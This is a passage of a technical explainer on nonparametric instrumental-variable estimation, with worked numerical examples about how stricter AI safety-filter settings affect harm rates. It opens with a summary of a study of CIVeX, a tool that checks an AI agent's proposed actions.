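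*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) examines hidden causes. CIVeX is a program that checks an AI agent's proposed actions, such as adding an index to a database or restarting a service, before the agent carries them out. It uses a diagram of what causes what to determine whether the logs can establish an action's effect. It then outputs an instruction to go ahead, drop the action, run an experiment first or abstain.

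Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated cases from six kinds of workflow. Each case has a built-in true effect, and roughly half of the actions are harmful. Confounding is moderate in 1,050 cases. In the other 840, which Rovai calls adversarial, a hidden cause strongly influences both the action and the outcome. PolicyGate, one of the rival methods, evaluates an action by its correlation with outcomes in the logs. The main measure of error is the share of all cases in which a method carries out a harmful action.

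| | Harmful actions carried out | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGate, moderate | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| PolicyGate, adversarial | 28.3% | 24.0% |
| CIVeX, moderate | 0.0% | 79.9% |
| CIVeX, adversarial | 0.0% | 84.9% |

PolicyGate did better than CIVeX under moderate confounding, where the correlations were biased but had the right sign. Under adversarial confounding, PolicyGate did worse than always abstaining, which was right in 45.5% of cases.

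In a separate run, Rovai varied the strength of the hidden cause. PolicyGate carried out harmful actions in at most 0.2% of cases at strengths up to 1.5, then in 5.1% at 2.0, 30.5% at 2.5 and 44.1% at 3.0. As in the linear example, confounding makes a yes-or-no decision wrong only once it is strong enough to outweigh the true effect.

A developer can't use these error rates to estimate how common sign reversal is, because Rovai chose the strength and direction of the hidden cause in the adversarial cases so that the correlation would have the wrong sign. Rovai calls this "a *definitional* adversary, not an empirical one". The simulations show that reversal is possible and that a method that relies on correlations will get the sign wrong when it happens.

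CIVeX achieved its clean record with a diagram that showed which cases had a hidden cause and a simulation that supplied perfect randomized data whenever it requested an experiment. Without those experiments, it did no better in the adversarial cases than always abstaining, because it could detect that the logs were unusable but could not correct them.

Rovai also ran a small test on real logs from a Japanese fashion retailer, which had chosen some recommendations by algorithm and others at random. Half of the products that looked better than average in the algorithm's logs were below average when the retailer showed them at random. But each log had only 10,000 displays of 80 products, so chance alone could account for many of these reversals.

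## How does an instrument recover the response function?

In the worked example where regression gave a slope of +1.2, an analyst with the instrument z can recover the true slope by dividing two covariances:

cov(z,y)/cov(z,x) = −3/0.5 = −6

Customers at z = 1 have settings half a step stricter, on average, than customers at z = 0, and they have 3 fewer harms per 100,000 conversations. Because z and u are independent, average hidden danger is the same in both groups, so the difference in settings must account for the whole difference in harm. A full step therefore removes 3 / 0.5 = 6 harms per 100,000 conversations.

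The same result follows from taking the covariance of z with both sides of y = a + bx + e, which gives cov(z,y) = b × cov(z,x) + cov(z,e). For a valid instrument the last term is zero, so b = cov(z,y) / cov(z,x). The analyst does not have to measure u. Economists call the relation between z and x the first stage and the relation between z and y the reduced form, so the estimate is the reduced form divided by the first stage.

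This division produces a single number, which describes g fully only if g is a straight line. For filters, g is probably curved, since adding a filter in the Jev test made far more difference than tightening it. A developer choosing a threshold wants to know where the curve flattens, which a single slope can't show.

### The integral equation

To do without the straight line, start again from y = g(x) + e and average both sides over the units that share a value of the instrument:

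E[y|z] = E[g(x)|z] + E[e|z]

If the instrument is valid, the remainder e averages zero at each value of z, that is, E[e|z] = 0. This condition is stronger than the linear method's, which only requires z and e to be uncorrelated. They could be uncorrelated even if customers at both extremes of z were unusually dangerous and those in the middle unusually safe.

With that term gone, the equation becomes

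E[y|z] = ∫ g(x) f(x|z) dx

where f(x|z) describes how common each setting is among units with instrument value z. The integral is an average of g over those settings, weighted by how often they occur.

As Newey points out, the data identify both E[y|z] and f(x|z). An analyst can estimate E[y|z] by regressing harm on the instrument, and f(x|z) by tabulating the settings at each value of the instrument. The equation doesn't include E[y|x], the misleading regression, and its only unknown is g.

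Finding g is an inverse problem because the analyst has the average harm at each z and needs the curve that produced those averages. Each average blends harm at many settings, much as each point in a blurred photograph blends light from neighboring parts of the scene. The equation relating g to these averages is an integral equation of the first kind, meaning that the unknown function appears only inside the integral.

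Newey and Powell presented their work on this problem at a meeting of the Econometric Society in December 1988 and circulated a paper in 1989. *Econometrica* published the results in September 2003. By then economists often cited the 1989 version but had trouble finding a copy, so the research center cemmap later issued it as *Instrumental variables estimation for nonparametric models* (Newey and Powell, 2017).

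### Three settings and three teams

With only a few settings, the integral is a short sum and the equation can be solved by hand. Suppose a filter has three settings (lenient, medium and strict) and a lottery assigns each new customer to one of three setup teams. Team A puts 60% of its customers on lenient, 30% on medium and 10% on strict. Team B's shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, and Team C's are 10%, 30% and 60%. The team is the instrument, and we assume it affects harm only through the setting it chooses.

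The true response function is 30 harms per 100,000 conversations at lenient, 18 at medium and 12 at strict. The analyst doesn't know this. Within each team, staff give the stricter settings to the customers they consider more dangerous, and their judgment is good. With one invented pattern of hidden danger, identical across teams, the log looks like this:

| Average harm in the log | Lenient | Medium | Strict | All customers |
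|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 26 | 22 | 24 | 24.6 |
| Team B | 22 | 18 | 20 | 19.8 |
| Team C | 18 | 14 | 16 | 15.6 |
| All teams | 24 | 18 | 18 | 20.0 |
| True response (g) | 30 | 18 | 12 | |

Moving everyone from medium to strict would remove a third of the harm. But an analyst who compared settings across all teams would find 18 harms at both, and might recommend abolishing the strict setting because it refuses more harmless requests for no apparent benefit. Comparing settings within a team would be even more misleading, since in every team the strict customers have more harm than the medium ones.

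The right-hand column is free of this problem. The lottery gave each team the same mix of customers, so the teams' overall averages differ only because their settings do. These averages are E[y|z], and the integral equation becomes three ordinary equations:

0.6 g(lenient) + 0.3 g(medium) + 0.1 g(strict) = 24.6

0.3 g(lenient) + 0.4 g(medium) + 0.3 g(strict) = 19.8

0.1 g(lenient) + 0.3 g(medium) + 0.6 g(strict) = 15.6

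Solving them amounts to inverting the 3 × 3 matrix of shares on the left. The inverse has the rows (3, −3, 1), (−3, 7, −3) and (1, −3, 3), so

g(lenient) = 3 × 24.6 − 3 × 19.8 + 1 × 15.6 = 30

g(medium) = −3 × 24.6 + 7 × 19.8 − 3 × 15.6 = 18

g(strict) = 1 × 24.6 − 3 × 19.8 + 3 × 15.6 = 12

The weights 3, −3 and 1 combine the three teams' shares into those of a hypothetical team that puts every customer on lenient. Three times Team A's lenient share, minus three times Team B's, plus Team C's, is 1.8 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and the same calculation gives zero for the medium and strict shares. Applying these weights to the teams' harm averages therefore gives g(lenient).

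Skipping this step and matching each team's average harm to its average setting would give the wrong response function. Team B's average setting is medium and its average harm is 19.8, but g(medium) is 18. Team B also has lenient and strict customers, and because the curve flattens, the extra harm at lenient outweighs the reduction at strict.

The linear method also errs, because it gives every step the same effect. If lenient, medium and strict are numbered 1, 2 and 3, Team C's average setting is one step stricter than Team A's and its harm is 9 lower, so the estimated slope is −9. The true change in harm is −12 from lenient to medium and −6 from medium to strict. A developer relying on the linear estimate would therefore undervalue the first step and overvalue the second.

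All of this relies on the additive model. If the filter helped some customers more than others, and staff took that into account, the three equations would still have a solution, but that solution might not be g.

### When only one curve fits

The three-team example worked because no other set of harm levels satisfies the equations. Suppose that Team B didn't exist. The analyst would then have two equations, from Teams A and C, and three unknowns. Each of these response functions fits both equations exactly:

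| Lenient | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 33 | 11 | 15 |
| 27 | 25 | 9 |

In the second row, the strict setting causes more harm than the medium one. In the third row, nearly all the benefit comes from going to strict. Data from more customers wouldn't help to choose between the three curves, because they all imply averages of 24.6 for Team A and 15.6 for Team C. The curves differ by multiples of (3, −7, 3), which averages to zero in both teams, so adding any multiple of it to g leaves the averages unchanged.

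An instrument with two values therefore can't identify three free harm levels, but it can still identify some differences between them. In this example, every curve that fits the data has 18 fewer harms at strict than at lenient, because the pattern changes both by the same amount. Assumptions about the shape of the curve also help. If the analyst assumes that a stricter setting never increases harm, g(medium) must lie between 13.8 and 26.4. Assuming a straight line gives a single curve, with 20.1 harms at medium, but the two teams' data can't test this assumption.

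Newey and Powell state the general condition for a unique answer. If two curves both solve the integral equation, their difference, δ(x), must average zero at every value of the instrument. The solution is therefore unique if

E[δ(x)|z] = 0 for every z only when δ(x) = 0

Statisticians call this property completeness. (Strictly, δ may differ from zero at settings that have no chance of occurring.) With a finite number of settings, it holds exactly when the rank of the matrix of shares equals the number of settings. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. It can't exceed the number of rows, and each row corresponds to one value of the instrument, so the instrument needs at least as many values as there are settings.

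An instrument can take enough values and still fail the rank condition. If Team B put 35% of customers on lenient, 30% on medium and 35% on strict, its shares would be exactly halfway between those of Teams A and C. Its average harm would be 20.1, also exactly halfway. The analyst could have calculated that from Teams A and C alone, so the three teams would give only two useful equations.

Andrews (2017), in *Examples of L2-complete and boundedly-complete distributions*, describes a version of completeness more plainly as the condition that every non-constant function of x is correlated with some function of z. The linear method needs this for only one function, x itself. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Demand without Exogenous Product Characteristics* (2025), an analyst arrives at completeness by adding more shapes the curve might take, and requiring each to be correlated with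 the instrument, until the list includes every function.

Some familiar distributions meet this demand. Newey and Powell proved that completeness holds for a large class called exponential families. In the form that *Identification and estimation of the conditional average treatment effect* (2026) restates, adapted to the notation here, the density of settings has to look like

f(x|z) = s(x) t(z) exp(μ(z)τ(x))

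where s(x) is positive, τ takes a different value at each setting, and μ(z) covers at least a whole interval as z varies. The linear example qualifies if its variables follow bell curves. The settings at a given z then have mean 0.5z and variance 0.75, which makes τ(x) = x and μ(z) = 0.5z/0.75. With the full curve E[y|z], an analyst could have recovered g there without assuming that it was a line.

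Completeness can fail even for an instrument with many values. For example, a dial's default may be at its midpoint, and the instrument may make staff depart from it more often, upward and downward equally. Tilting g around the midpoint would then add as much harm on one side as it removed on the other, leaving average harm unchanged at every value of the instrument. The analyst could learn something about how g curves, but not whether stricter settings reduce harm.

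A more common obstacle arises when the dial is continuous but the instrument takes only a few values. Completeness is then impossible, because the dial has infinitely many positions and each value of the instrument supplies only one equation. *Iterative Estimation of Nonparametric Regressions with Continuous Endogenous Variables and Discrete Instruments* (2019) notes that this rules out many practical applications, and explores a stronger assumption instead, that the whole distribution of e, not just its average, is the same at every value of the instrument. This seems hard to defend for filters, because if strict settings help dangerous customers most, harm rates will be less spread out under a strict team than under a lenient one.

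An analyst could instead divide the dial into three bands and treat them as three settings. This restores the 3 × 3 matrix, but only if harm is the same throughout each band or all teams use the positions within a band in the same proportions.

If a developer adjusts both a filter on requests and a filter on replies in response to hidden danger, x has two parts, one for each filter. When the variables are jointly normal, *Iterative Estimation* requires at least one instrument for each part. A single lottery that made both filters stricter together would not separate their effects.

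### Can an analyst check completeness?

With three settings and a large log, the analyst can estimate the matrix of shares and test whether its rank is three. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) lists such rank tests among the methods for discrete data. A developer whose filter has a few presets is therefore better placed to make this check than one whose filter has a continuous dial.

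In the example, the response function (30, 18, 12) equals its average of 20, plus 9 times a slope (1, 0, −1), plus 1 times a bend (1, −2, 1). Averaging over the teams' shares halves the slope and cuts the bend to a tenth, so the team averages are 20, plus 4.5 times the slope, plus 0.1 times the bend, or 24.6, 19.8 and 15.6. The analyst recovers g by dividing the coefficients 4.5 and 0.1 by the multipliers 0.5 and 0.1, which gives back 9 and 1. If either multiplier is zero, the team averages don't depend on that part of the curve, and completeness fails. Checking for this is feasible because there are only two multipliers.

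A continuous dial allows curves with any number of bends, and each independent shape has its own multiplier. Newey explains that these multipliers (eigenvalues) approach zero as the list of shapes goes on. Completeness requires that none of them is exactly zero. But we can't tell from a finite log whether a multiplier is zero or just tiny, and with a continuous dial there are always tiny ones.

Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2013) formalized this difficulty in *On the Testability of Identification in Some Nonparametric Models With Endogeneity*. For models that put few restrictions on how the variables are distributed, they gave conditions under which no test of completeness has power greater than its size. Size is the chance that a test reports completeness when it is absent, and power is the chance that it does so when completeness is present. A test that wrongly reports completeness at most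 5% of the time would therefore correctly report it at most 5% of the time, and the analyst could do as well by ignoring the log and reporting completeness at random with 5% probability.

The usual reply is that completeness, though untestable, would fail only by a strange coincidence. In the three-team example, Team B's shares would have to be an exact mixture of the other teams' shares, and shares picked at random would almost never be. Andrews extends this reasoning to continuous settings. He builds a large class of distributions from lists of multipliers and shows that those with no zeros on the list are generic, meaning that the exceptions are negligible in a precise mathematical sense. *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the multipliers as random draws from continuous distributions,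 so that the probability of any of them being exactly zero is zero.

Chen and colleagues consider completeness a weak condition when there are at least as many continuous instruments as settings to explain. It is weaker still if the analyst knows that g is bounded, because it then only has to rule out bounded differences between curves. A harm rate is bounded if each conversation counts at most once, because it can't exceed 100,000 per 100,000 conversations.

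Andrews also proves that incomplete distributions are dense in the same class, so every complete distribution has incomplete ones arbitrarily close to it. This is compatible with the first result, just as fractions lie arbitrarily close to every number on a ruler even though a point chosen at random has zero probability of landing on one. The tests don't work because incomplete distributions are always close by, but the assumption is still plausible because almost all distributions in the class are complete.

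How far a developer can rely on the genericity argument depends on how the settings were chosen. The argument treats the first stage as a random draw, but companies set filters by rules, and rules can produce the special cases in which completeness fails. For example, a rollout in two waves gives the instrument only two values, and a policy of allowing equal exceptions in both directions produces the symmetry described above. Asking how the instrument works is a more useful way to find such problems than running a statistical test. For smoother cases, economists mostly assume completeness, and *Testing the Validity of Instrumental Variable Sets in Causal Additive Models* (2026) still does so.

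Freyberger (2017), in *On Completeness and Consistency in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Models*, offers a way around the impossibility result by testing how far apart the curves that fit can be, rather than whether exactly one curve fits. The data can provide evidence that this distance is very small, even for some distributions that are not complete, and the method estimates an upper limit on it. The distance is closer to what a developer needs to know, because having several curves that fit the log hardly matters if g(strict) is between 11.9 and 12.1 on all of them.

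A unique solution may still be useless in practice. Chen and colleagues caution that their result does not address how strong the identification is. In the three-team example, the bend in the response function changes the team averages by only 0.1 or 0.2 harms per 100,000 conversations. If the bend's multiplier were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the matrix would still have rank three and g would still be the only solution, but the bend would change the averages by at most 0.002.

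## Why is the recovery unstable, and how is it stabilised?

In the three-team example, the analyst knew each team's average harm exactly. In practice these averages are estimates from a finite log. Suppose the estimates for Teams A and C are 0.5 harms per 100,000 conversations too high, and the estimate for Team B is 1 too low. The analyst then has 25.1, 18.8 and 16.1 instead of 24.6, 19.8 and 15.6, and the same weights as before give

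g(lenient) = 3 × 25.1 − 3 × 18.8 + 1 × 16.1 = 35

g(medium) = −3 × 25.1 + 7 × 18.8 − 3 × 16.1 = 8

g(strict) = 1 × 25.1 − 3 × 18.8 + 3 × 16.1 = 17

The true values are 30, 18 and 12. Medium now looks less than half as harmful as strict. A developer who believed this would move strict customers to medium, and their harm would rise by half.

The errors change the answers so much because of their pattern, which is 0.5 times the bend (1, −2, 1). Averaging shrinks a bend to a tenth of its size, so undoing the averaging turns errors of 0.5 and −1 into errors of 5 and −10. Other patterns are magnified less. If all three averages were 0.5 too high, all three answers would be 0.5 too high. If Team A's average were 0.5 too high and Team C's 0.5 too low, the errors would only double. Averaging multiplies each pattern by a fixed number, its eigenvalue, and undoing the averaging divides by that number.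 The three eigenvalues here are 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

With a continuous dial, the eigenvalues approach zero, so an arbitrarily small change in the averages can produce an arbitrarily large change in the answer. Mathematicians call such an inverse problem ill-posed. Horowitz (2011), in *Applied Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation*, works through a case in which g is a straight line, written as a sum of cosine waves, and the analyst already knows the first stage. With 10,000 observations, only the first four coefficients of that sum can be estimated with useful precision. Beyond the fourth, the typical error is much larger than the coefficient. Horowitz attributes this to a lack of information in the data, which a better estimator cannot fix.

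### Instrument strength and curvature

Newey shows how the problem depends on the strength of the instrument. Let x and z follow bell curves, each with variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Write g as a sum of a constant, a line, a quadratic, a cubic and so on, with each polynomial scaled to have variance 1 and chosen to be uncorrelated with the others. Averaging over the settings at each value of the instrument then shrinks the polynomial of degree k by a factor of ρ^k:

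E[p_k(x)|z] = ρ^k p_k(z)

(Newey numbers the polynomials from one, and the exponent in the printed formula is one too high. The ratios below come out the same.)

To recover the degree-k coefficient of g, the analyst divides the matching coefficient of E[y|z] by ρ^k, which multiplies its variance by 1/ρ^(2k). In the simplest case, where g is flat and the noise is equally large everywhere, each extra degree multiplies the variance by 1/ρ², where ρ² is the first-stage R², the share of the variation in settings that the instrument explains. In other cases the ratio differs, but the variance still grows quickly.

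Newey applies this formula to two well-known studies. One used quarter of birth as an instrument for years of schooling, with an R² of 0.00133. The formula implies that the quadratic coefficient has about 750 times the variance of the linear one, so its confidence interval is more than 25 times as wide. The linear estimate was already imprecise, so Newey thinks it would be very hard to find any curvature. The other study used income as an instrument for household spending, with an R² of about 0.25, so the variance ratio is only about 4.

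The worked example with a true slope of −6 also has an R² of 0.25. If its response function were curved, the quadratic, cubic and quartic coefficients would have 4, 16 and 64 times the variance of the linear one. An instrument strong enough to show that stricter filters reduce harm can therefore still be far too weak to show where the reduction levels off.

High-degree wiggles in g are practically impossible to recover, even with this fairly strong instrument. Adding a degree-20 wiggle with a standard deviation of 10 harms to g would change the averages at each z by only about 0.00001 harms.

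### Fitting only a few shapes

Since the data say almost nothing about fine detail, the analyst has to limit it in some other way. This is regularization, and it stabilizes the answer at the price of some bias. The simplest version builds g from a small number of shapes. Newey describes the procedure, which works as follows with three shapes:

1. Choose simple functions of the setting, such as 1, x and x², whose weighted sum will stand in for g.
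2. Choose at least as many functions of the instrument, such as 1, z and z².
3. Regress each function of the setting on the functions of the instrument, and keep the predicted values. These are estimates of E[x|z] and E[x²|z].
4. Regress harm on the predicted values to get the weights γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃.
5. Apply the weights to the original functions, so that the estimate of g(x) is γ₁ + γ₂x + γ₃x².

This is two-stage least squares, which any statistics package can run. The most likely mistake is to predict x in step 3 and then square the prediction. The square of an average differs from the average of the squares, so this repeats the error of matching each team's average harm to its average setting.

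With the erroneous averages from the three-team example, using three shapes reproduces the bad estimates of 35, 8 and 17. Using only two shapes, a constant and a line, gives 29, 20 and 11. The line can't show that the first step of tightening reduces harm more than the second, but the largest error falls from 10 to 2.

An analyst with a larger log can use more shapes. Horowitz regards this as the practical difference between a nonparametric method and an ordinary quadratic regression. The nonparametric analyst treats the quadratic as an approximation that should gain more shapes as the sample grows, while an analyst running the ordinary regression treats it as exact and usually overstates the precision of the results.

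Newey's simulations give a rough idea of the sample sizes needed. With an R² of 0.25, 90% confidence intervals for g at the average setting contained the true value about 90% of the time with 100 observations when g was fitted as a constant, 500 when it was fitted as a line and 2,500 when it was fitted as a quadratic. With an R² of 0.1, Newey used 1,200 observations for the line. The true curve was flat, so approximation error did not affect these intervals.

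### Penalizing large answers

Another approach keeps all the shapes but discourages large coefficients. Write r for the list of average harms and T for the averaging step that turns g into those averages. In the example, T is the matrix of shares. Tikhonov regularization, named after the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, chooses the g that minimizes

|Tg − r|² + α|g|²

The first term measures how badly g fits the averages. The second is a penalty on the size of g, and α sets its weight. The solution is

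g = (αI + T\*T)⁻¹T\*r

where T\* is the transpose of T and I is the identity matrix. When α is zero, this is the exact solution from before. When α is positive, a pattern with eigenvalue μ is multiplied by μ/(μ² + α) instead of 1/μ. With α = 0.03 and the erroneous averages, the calculation is:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Size in the averages | Exact factor | Factor with penalty | Size in the answer |
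|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.97 | 19.4 |
| Slope (1, 0, −1) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.79 | 8.0 |
| Bend (1, −2, 1) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Adding the patterns together gives estimates of 29.0 harms at the lenient setting, 16.4 at medium and 12.9 at strict. These are in the right order again because the penalty cuts the magnification of the bend from 10 to 2.5, while barely changing the level.

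The same penalty introduces errors when the averages are correct. It gives 27.7, 18.9 and 11.6 instead of 30, 18 and 12, and understates the benefit of going from lenient to strict by about a tenth. The analyst accepts errors of up to 2.3 harms with perfect data to avoid errors of 10 with slightly wrong data.

Part of this bias is unnecessary, because the penalty pulls every harm level toward zero and we have no reason to think that harm is near zero. Newey's version lets the analyst choose which coefficients to penalize. Penalizing only the bend pulls the curve toward a straight line and gives estimates of 30.5, 17.0 and 12.5 with the erroneous averages.

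Hall and Horowitz (2005) proved in *Nonparametric Methods for Inference in the Presence of Instrumental Variables* that, under their assumptions, estimators with a Tikhonov penalty approach the true curve as fast as any method can. That rate is still slow. Horowitz compares the convergence rates of ordinary and instrumental-variable estimates when the functions involved have two derivatives. Ignoring constants, those rates imply that halving the error takes about 6 times as much data for an ordinary regression curve and about 23 times as much for an instrumental-variable one.

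If x and z follow bell curves, the error shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the sample size. For a g with two derivatives, an analyst who starts with 10,000 observations would need about 450,000 to halve the error and 100 million to halve it again. A smooth first stage makes g harder to recover because it blurs away more of g's detail.

### How much regularization to use

A penalty of 0.03 worked well above, but we could see that only because we knew the true curve. Other values give very different answers from the same erroneous averages:

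| Penalty (α) | Lenient | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 17.0 |
| 0.001 | 34.4 | 9.1 | 16.5 |
| 0.03 | 29.0 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 8.3 |
| True response | 30 | 18 | 12 |

Theory gives the rate at which α should shrink as the log grows, but not the value to use for a particular log. The usual way to tune a statistical model is cross-validation, which means setting some data aside and choosing the version that predicts them best. It fails here because it would favour the confounded regression, E[y|x], which is the best predictor of harm from strictness.

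As an informal rule, Newey suggests adding shapes until the standard errors are large compared with the change that each new shape makes to the answer. *Adaptive Estimation and Uniform Confidence Bands for Nonparametric Structural Functions and Elasticities* (Chen, Christensen and Kankanala, 2021) automates a similar idea. Its procedure picks the smallest number of shapes whose curve differs from the curves with more shapes by no more than chance would explain. The analyst doesn't have to know how smooth g is or how strong the instrument is.

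They tested the procedure on simulated trade data modeled on a real set of 1,522 pairs of countries. The table gives the largest error anywhere on the estimated curve, averaged over 1,000 samples. (The curve is an elasticity, which is a kind of slope.)

| Number of shapes | 761 observations | 1,522 | 6,088 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 2.06 | 1.82 | 1.37 |
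| Chosen automatically | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

With 11 shapes, eight times as much data reduced the error by only a third. The automatic choice did slightly worse than always using four shapes, but an analyst wouldn't know in advance that four was right.

Chen, Christensen and Kankanala also construct confidence bands that should contain the entire curve with a chosen probability. In the simulations, their 95% bands did so more than 99% of the time, so they are conservative. An auditor could use such a band to reject the claim that a safeguard's strictness makes no difference if no flat line fits inside it.

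### Assuming that the curve never changes direction

In the three-team example, the erroneous averages implied that harm falls from lenient to medium and then rises again. An analyst who is sure that stricter settings never increase harm can rule out the rise. The best-fitting curve that never rises has 32.2 harms at lenient and 13.9 at both medium and strict. This curve reduces the largest error from 10 to about 4. But the strict setting still appears to prevent no more harm than medium, so a developer might remove it.

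Chetverikov and Wilhelm (2014), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimation Under Monotonicity*, explain why assuming a monotone curve helps so much. Solving an ill-posed problem turns noise mostly into large oscillations, and a monotone curve can't oscillate. They also require the instrument to be monotone, meaning that the whole distribution of settings shifts toward stricter ones as z rises. The three teams meet this condition because Team B has fewer lenient and more strict customers than Team A, and the same is true of Team C compared with Team B.

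Under both conditions, the bound on the estimation error doesn't depend on how ill-posed the problem is, provided that g is not too steep. This limit on steepness is looser for smaller samples, so with a small log, assuming monotonicity improves the estimate of even a fairly steep curve. As the log grows, the unconstrained estimate of a steadily falling curve is already monotone, so the assumption stops helping and the slow convergence rates return.

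For an auditor, the assumption looks circular, because whether a filter might increase harm is part of what the auditor wants to find out. For example, users might rephrase a blocked request until they get a worse answer. Chetverikov and Wilhelm show that the analyst can make the weaker assumption that g never changes direction, and then tell from the data whether it rises or falls. In the example with the teams, harm falls from Team A to Team C as settings get stricter, so g must fall too. Chetverikov and Wilhelm also propose tests of both conditions, though these may miss a small violation if the log is noisy.

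### Control functions

The methods so far all invert an average. The control-function approach avoids this by making a different assumption about how people choose settings. The analyst first regresses the setting on the instrument and keeps the residual, which is the part of the setting that the instrument doesn't explain, then regresses harm on the setting and the residual together.

In the worked example with a true slope of −6, the setting is x = 0.5z + 0.6u + v, so the residual is 0.6u + v. The residual measures hidden danger imperfectly, but it contains all of danger's effect on the setting. Regressing harm on the setting and the residual gives slopes of −6 and 9.6 respectively. Controlling for the instrument instead of the residual gave a slope of +3.6 on the setting. The two regressions fit the data equally well, but only the one with the residual compares customers with the same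 hidden danger on average.

If g is curved, the analyst fits one flexible curve to the setting and another to the residual. Once the residual is known, this is an ordinary regression, and the estimate of g improves with more data at the usual speed for such a regression. *Orthogonality conditions for convex regression* (2025) gives this speed as a reason to prefer the approach.

The price is the assumption that

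E[e|x, residual] = E[e|residual]

Under this assumption, once we know the residual, the setting gives no further information about danger. Suppose Team A's staff react strongly to worrying customers and Team C's staff hardly react at all. An unusually strict setting is then a warning sign in Team A but mostly chance in Team C, so the same residual means different things and the assumption fails. The integral equation would still hold because of the lottery. There can also be cases where the assumption holds and the integral equation fails. Horowitz notes that neither model is more general than the other, and knew of no statistical procedure that could distinguish them.

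A version of the approach also drops the requirement that the filter work equally well for everyone. *Debiasing Functionals of Conditional Distributions* (2026) describes it in three steps. First, the analyst estimates the distribution of settings at each value of the instrument z, which gives each customer's strictness rank among those with the same z. Second, the analyst regresses harm on the setting and this rank. Third, the analyst averages the predicted harm over all ranks, holding the setting fixed. This yields the average structural function that Imbens and Newey studied. The method needs a continuous setting, because customers who share one of three presets have no clear rank.

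Machine learning can estimate the first step, but it doesn't remove the need for assumptions. *Flow IV* (2025) discusses a method that trains a neural network to construct the control variable. To guarantee that the variable is valid, the analyst must still know something about the form of the rule that produced the settings, such as whether hidden influences add to the instrument's effect or multiply it.

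Chen, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *Double Machine Learning of Continuous Treatment Effects with Additive Instrumental Variables*, avoid the inversion in another way. They reweight the data so that an ordinary regression on the setting recovers g over one range of settings at a time. Their weights need an instrument that affects how common each setting is, and they prove that an instrument with two values generally can't do this for a continuous setting. Each value gives a curve of how common each setting is, and both curves enclose an area of one, so they must cross somewhere. The instrument provides no information where they cross. A rollout in two waves would have this problem. With three or more values, the curves need not all cross at the same point.

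### Machine-learning estimators

Several newer methods solve the integral equation with machine learning. They are most useful when g depends on many variables, such as the settings of several filters and dozens of customer traits, because the number of shapes g could take grows rapidly with the number of variables.

DeepIV, by Hartford and colleagues, uses two neural networks. The first learns the distribution of settings at each value of the instrument. The second represents g, and training adjusts it until its predictions, averaged over that distribution, match recorded harm. Kernel IV replaces the networks with two penalized regressions on a very large set of shapes, defined implicitly by a formula called a kernel. In adversarial methods, one model fits a response function, and a second, called a critic, is trained to find functions of the instrument that predict the first model's errors.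 If the response function is right, no such function exists, because e averages zero at every value of z.

| Method | Assumptions beyond a valid instrument |
|---|---|
| Series two-stage least squares | Additive errors, completeness, and a g that a few shapes can approximate |
| Kernel IV | Additive errors, completeness, and a g that is smooth by the kernel's standard |
| DeepIV | Additive errors, completeness, and an accurate estimate of the whole distribution of settings |
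| Adversarial methods | Additive errors, completeness, a critic flexible enough to find the errors, and training that converges |
| Control function | A residual or rank that accounts for the link between setting and danger, and settings that still vary among customers who share it |

Meunier, Li and colleagues (2024) compare these families in *Nonparametric Instrumental Regression via Kernel Methods is Minimax Optimal*. They warn that adversarial training can be unstable and may fail to converge, especially with deep networks. They also consider whole distributions difficult to estimate when there are many variables, which is a disadvantage for DeepIV. A practical advantage of two-stage methods is that the stages can use different datasets. A developer could estimate the first stage from configuration records and the second from incident reports, as long as both include the instrument.

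All of these methods still face the ill-posed problem. Meunier and colleagues prove that kernel IV converges as fast as any method can under their smoothness conditions, but still more slowly than ordinary regression. They also show that without completeness, kernel IV converges to the smallest curve that fits, as measured by the kernel, which may not be the true curve. An analyst could therefore get a stable, smooth and wrong answer without any warning. Confidence bands such as those in *Uniform inference for kernel instrumental variable regression* (2025) measure sampling uncertainty, not this error.

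### Estimating one number instead of a curve

A developer who makes small changes may not need the whole curve. Suppose it plans to move a random tenth of its lenient customers to medium and a random tenth of its medium customers to strict. In the three-team example, a third of all customers have each setting, so average harm changes by

0.1 × ⅓ × [g(medium) − g(lenient) + g(strict) − g(medium)] = 0.1 × ⅓ × (12 − 30) = −0.6

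The poorly estimated g(medium) cancels out. The estimated averages give 0.1 × ⅓ × (17 − 35), which is also −0.6, even though the average for every setting is badly wrong.

This summary is more stable than the estimated effect of moving one customer from medium to strict, although both come from the same log. If the three team averages have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the summary estimate of −0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05. The estimated effect of moving one customer from medium to strict is −6, with a standard error of about 6.2, which is roughly as large as the effect itself.

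For a continuous dial, the corresponding quantity is the average slope of g, which gives the effect of tightening every filter by the same small amount. If x and z follow bell curves, this average slope equals the linear method's ratio, cov(z,y)/cov(z,x), however curved g is. It can therefore be estimated as precisely as the linear coefficient.

In general, the analyst needs a set of weights a(z) on the values of the instrument that reproduces the summary directly from harm:

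summary = E[a(z)y]

For the plan above, the weights are −0.2 for Team A, 0 for Team B and 0.2 for Team C, so the summary is ⅓ × (−0.2 × 24.6 + 0.2 × 15.6) = −0.6. *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* (Bakhitov, 2026) explains that the error can shrink at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size only if such weights exist and have finite variance. The value of g at a single position on a continuous dial does not meet this condition. A developer can therefore hope to estimate the effect of a slight tightening across the board with ordinary precision, but not the harm rate at a threshold of exactly 0.50.

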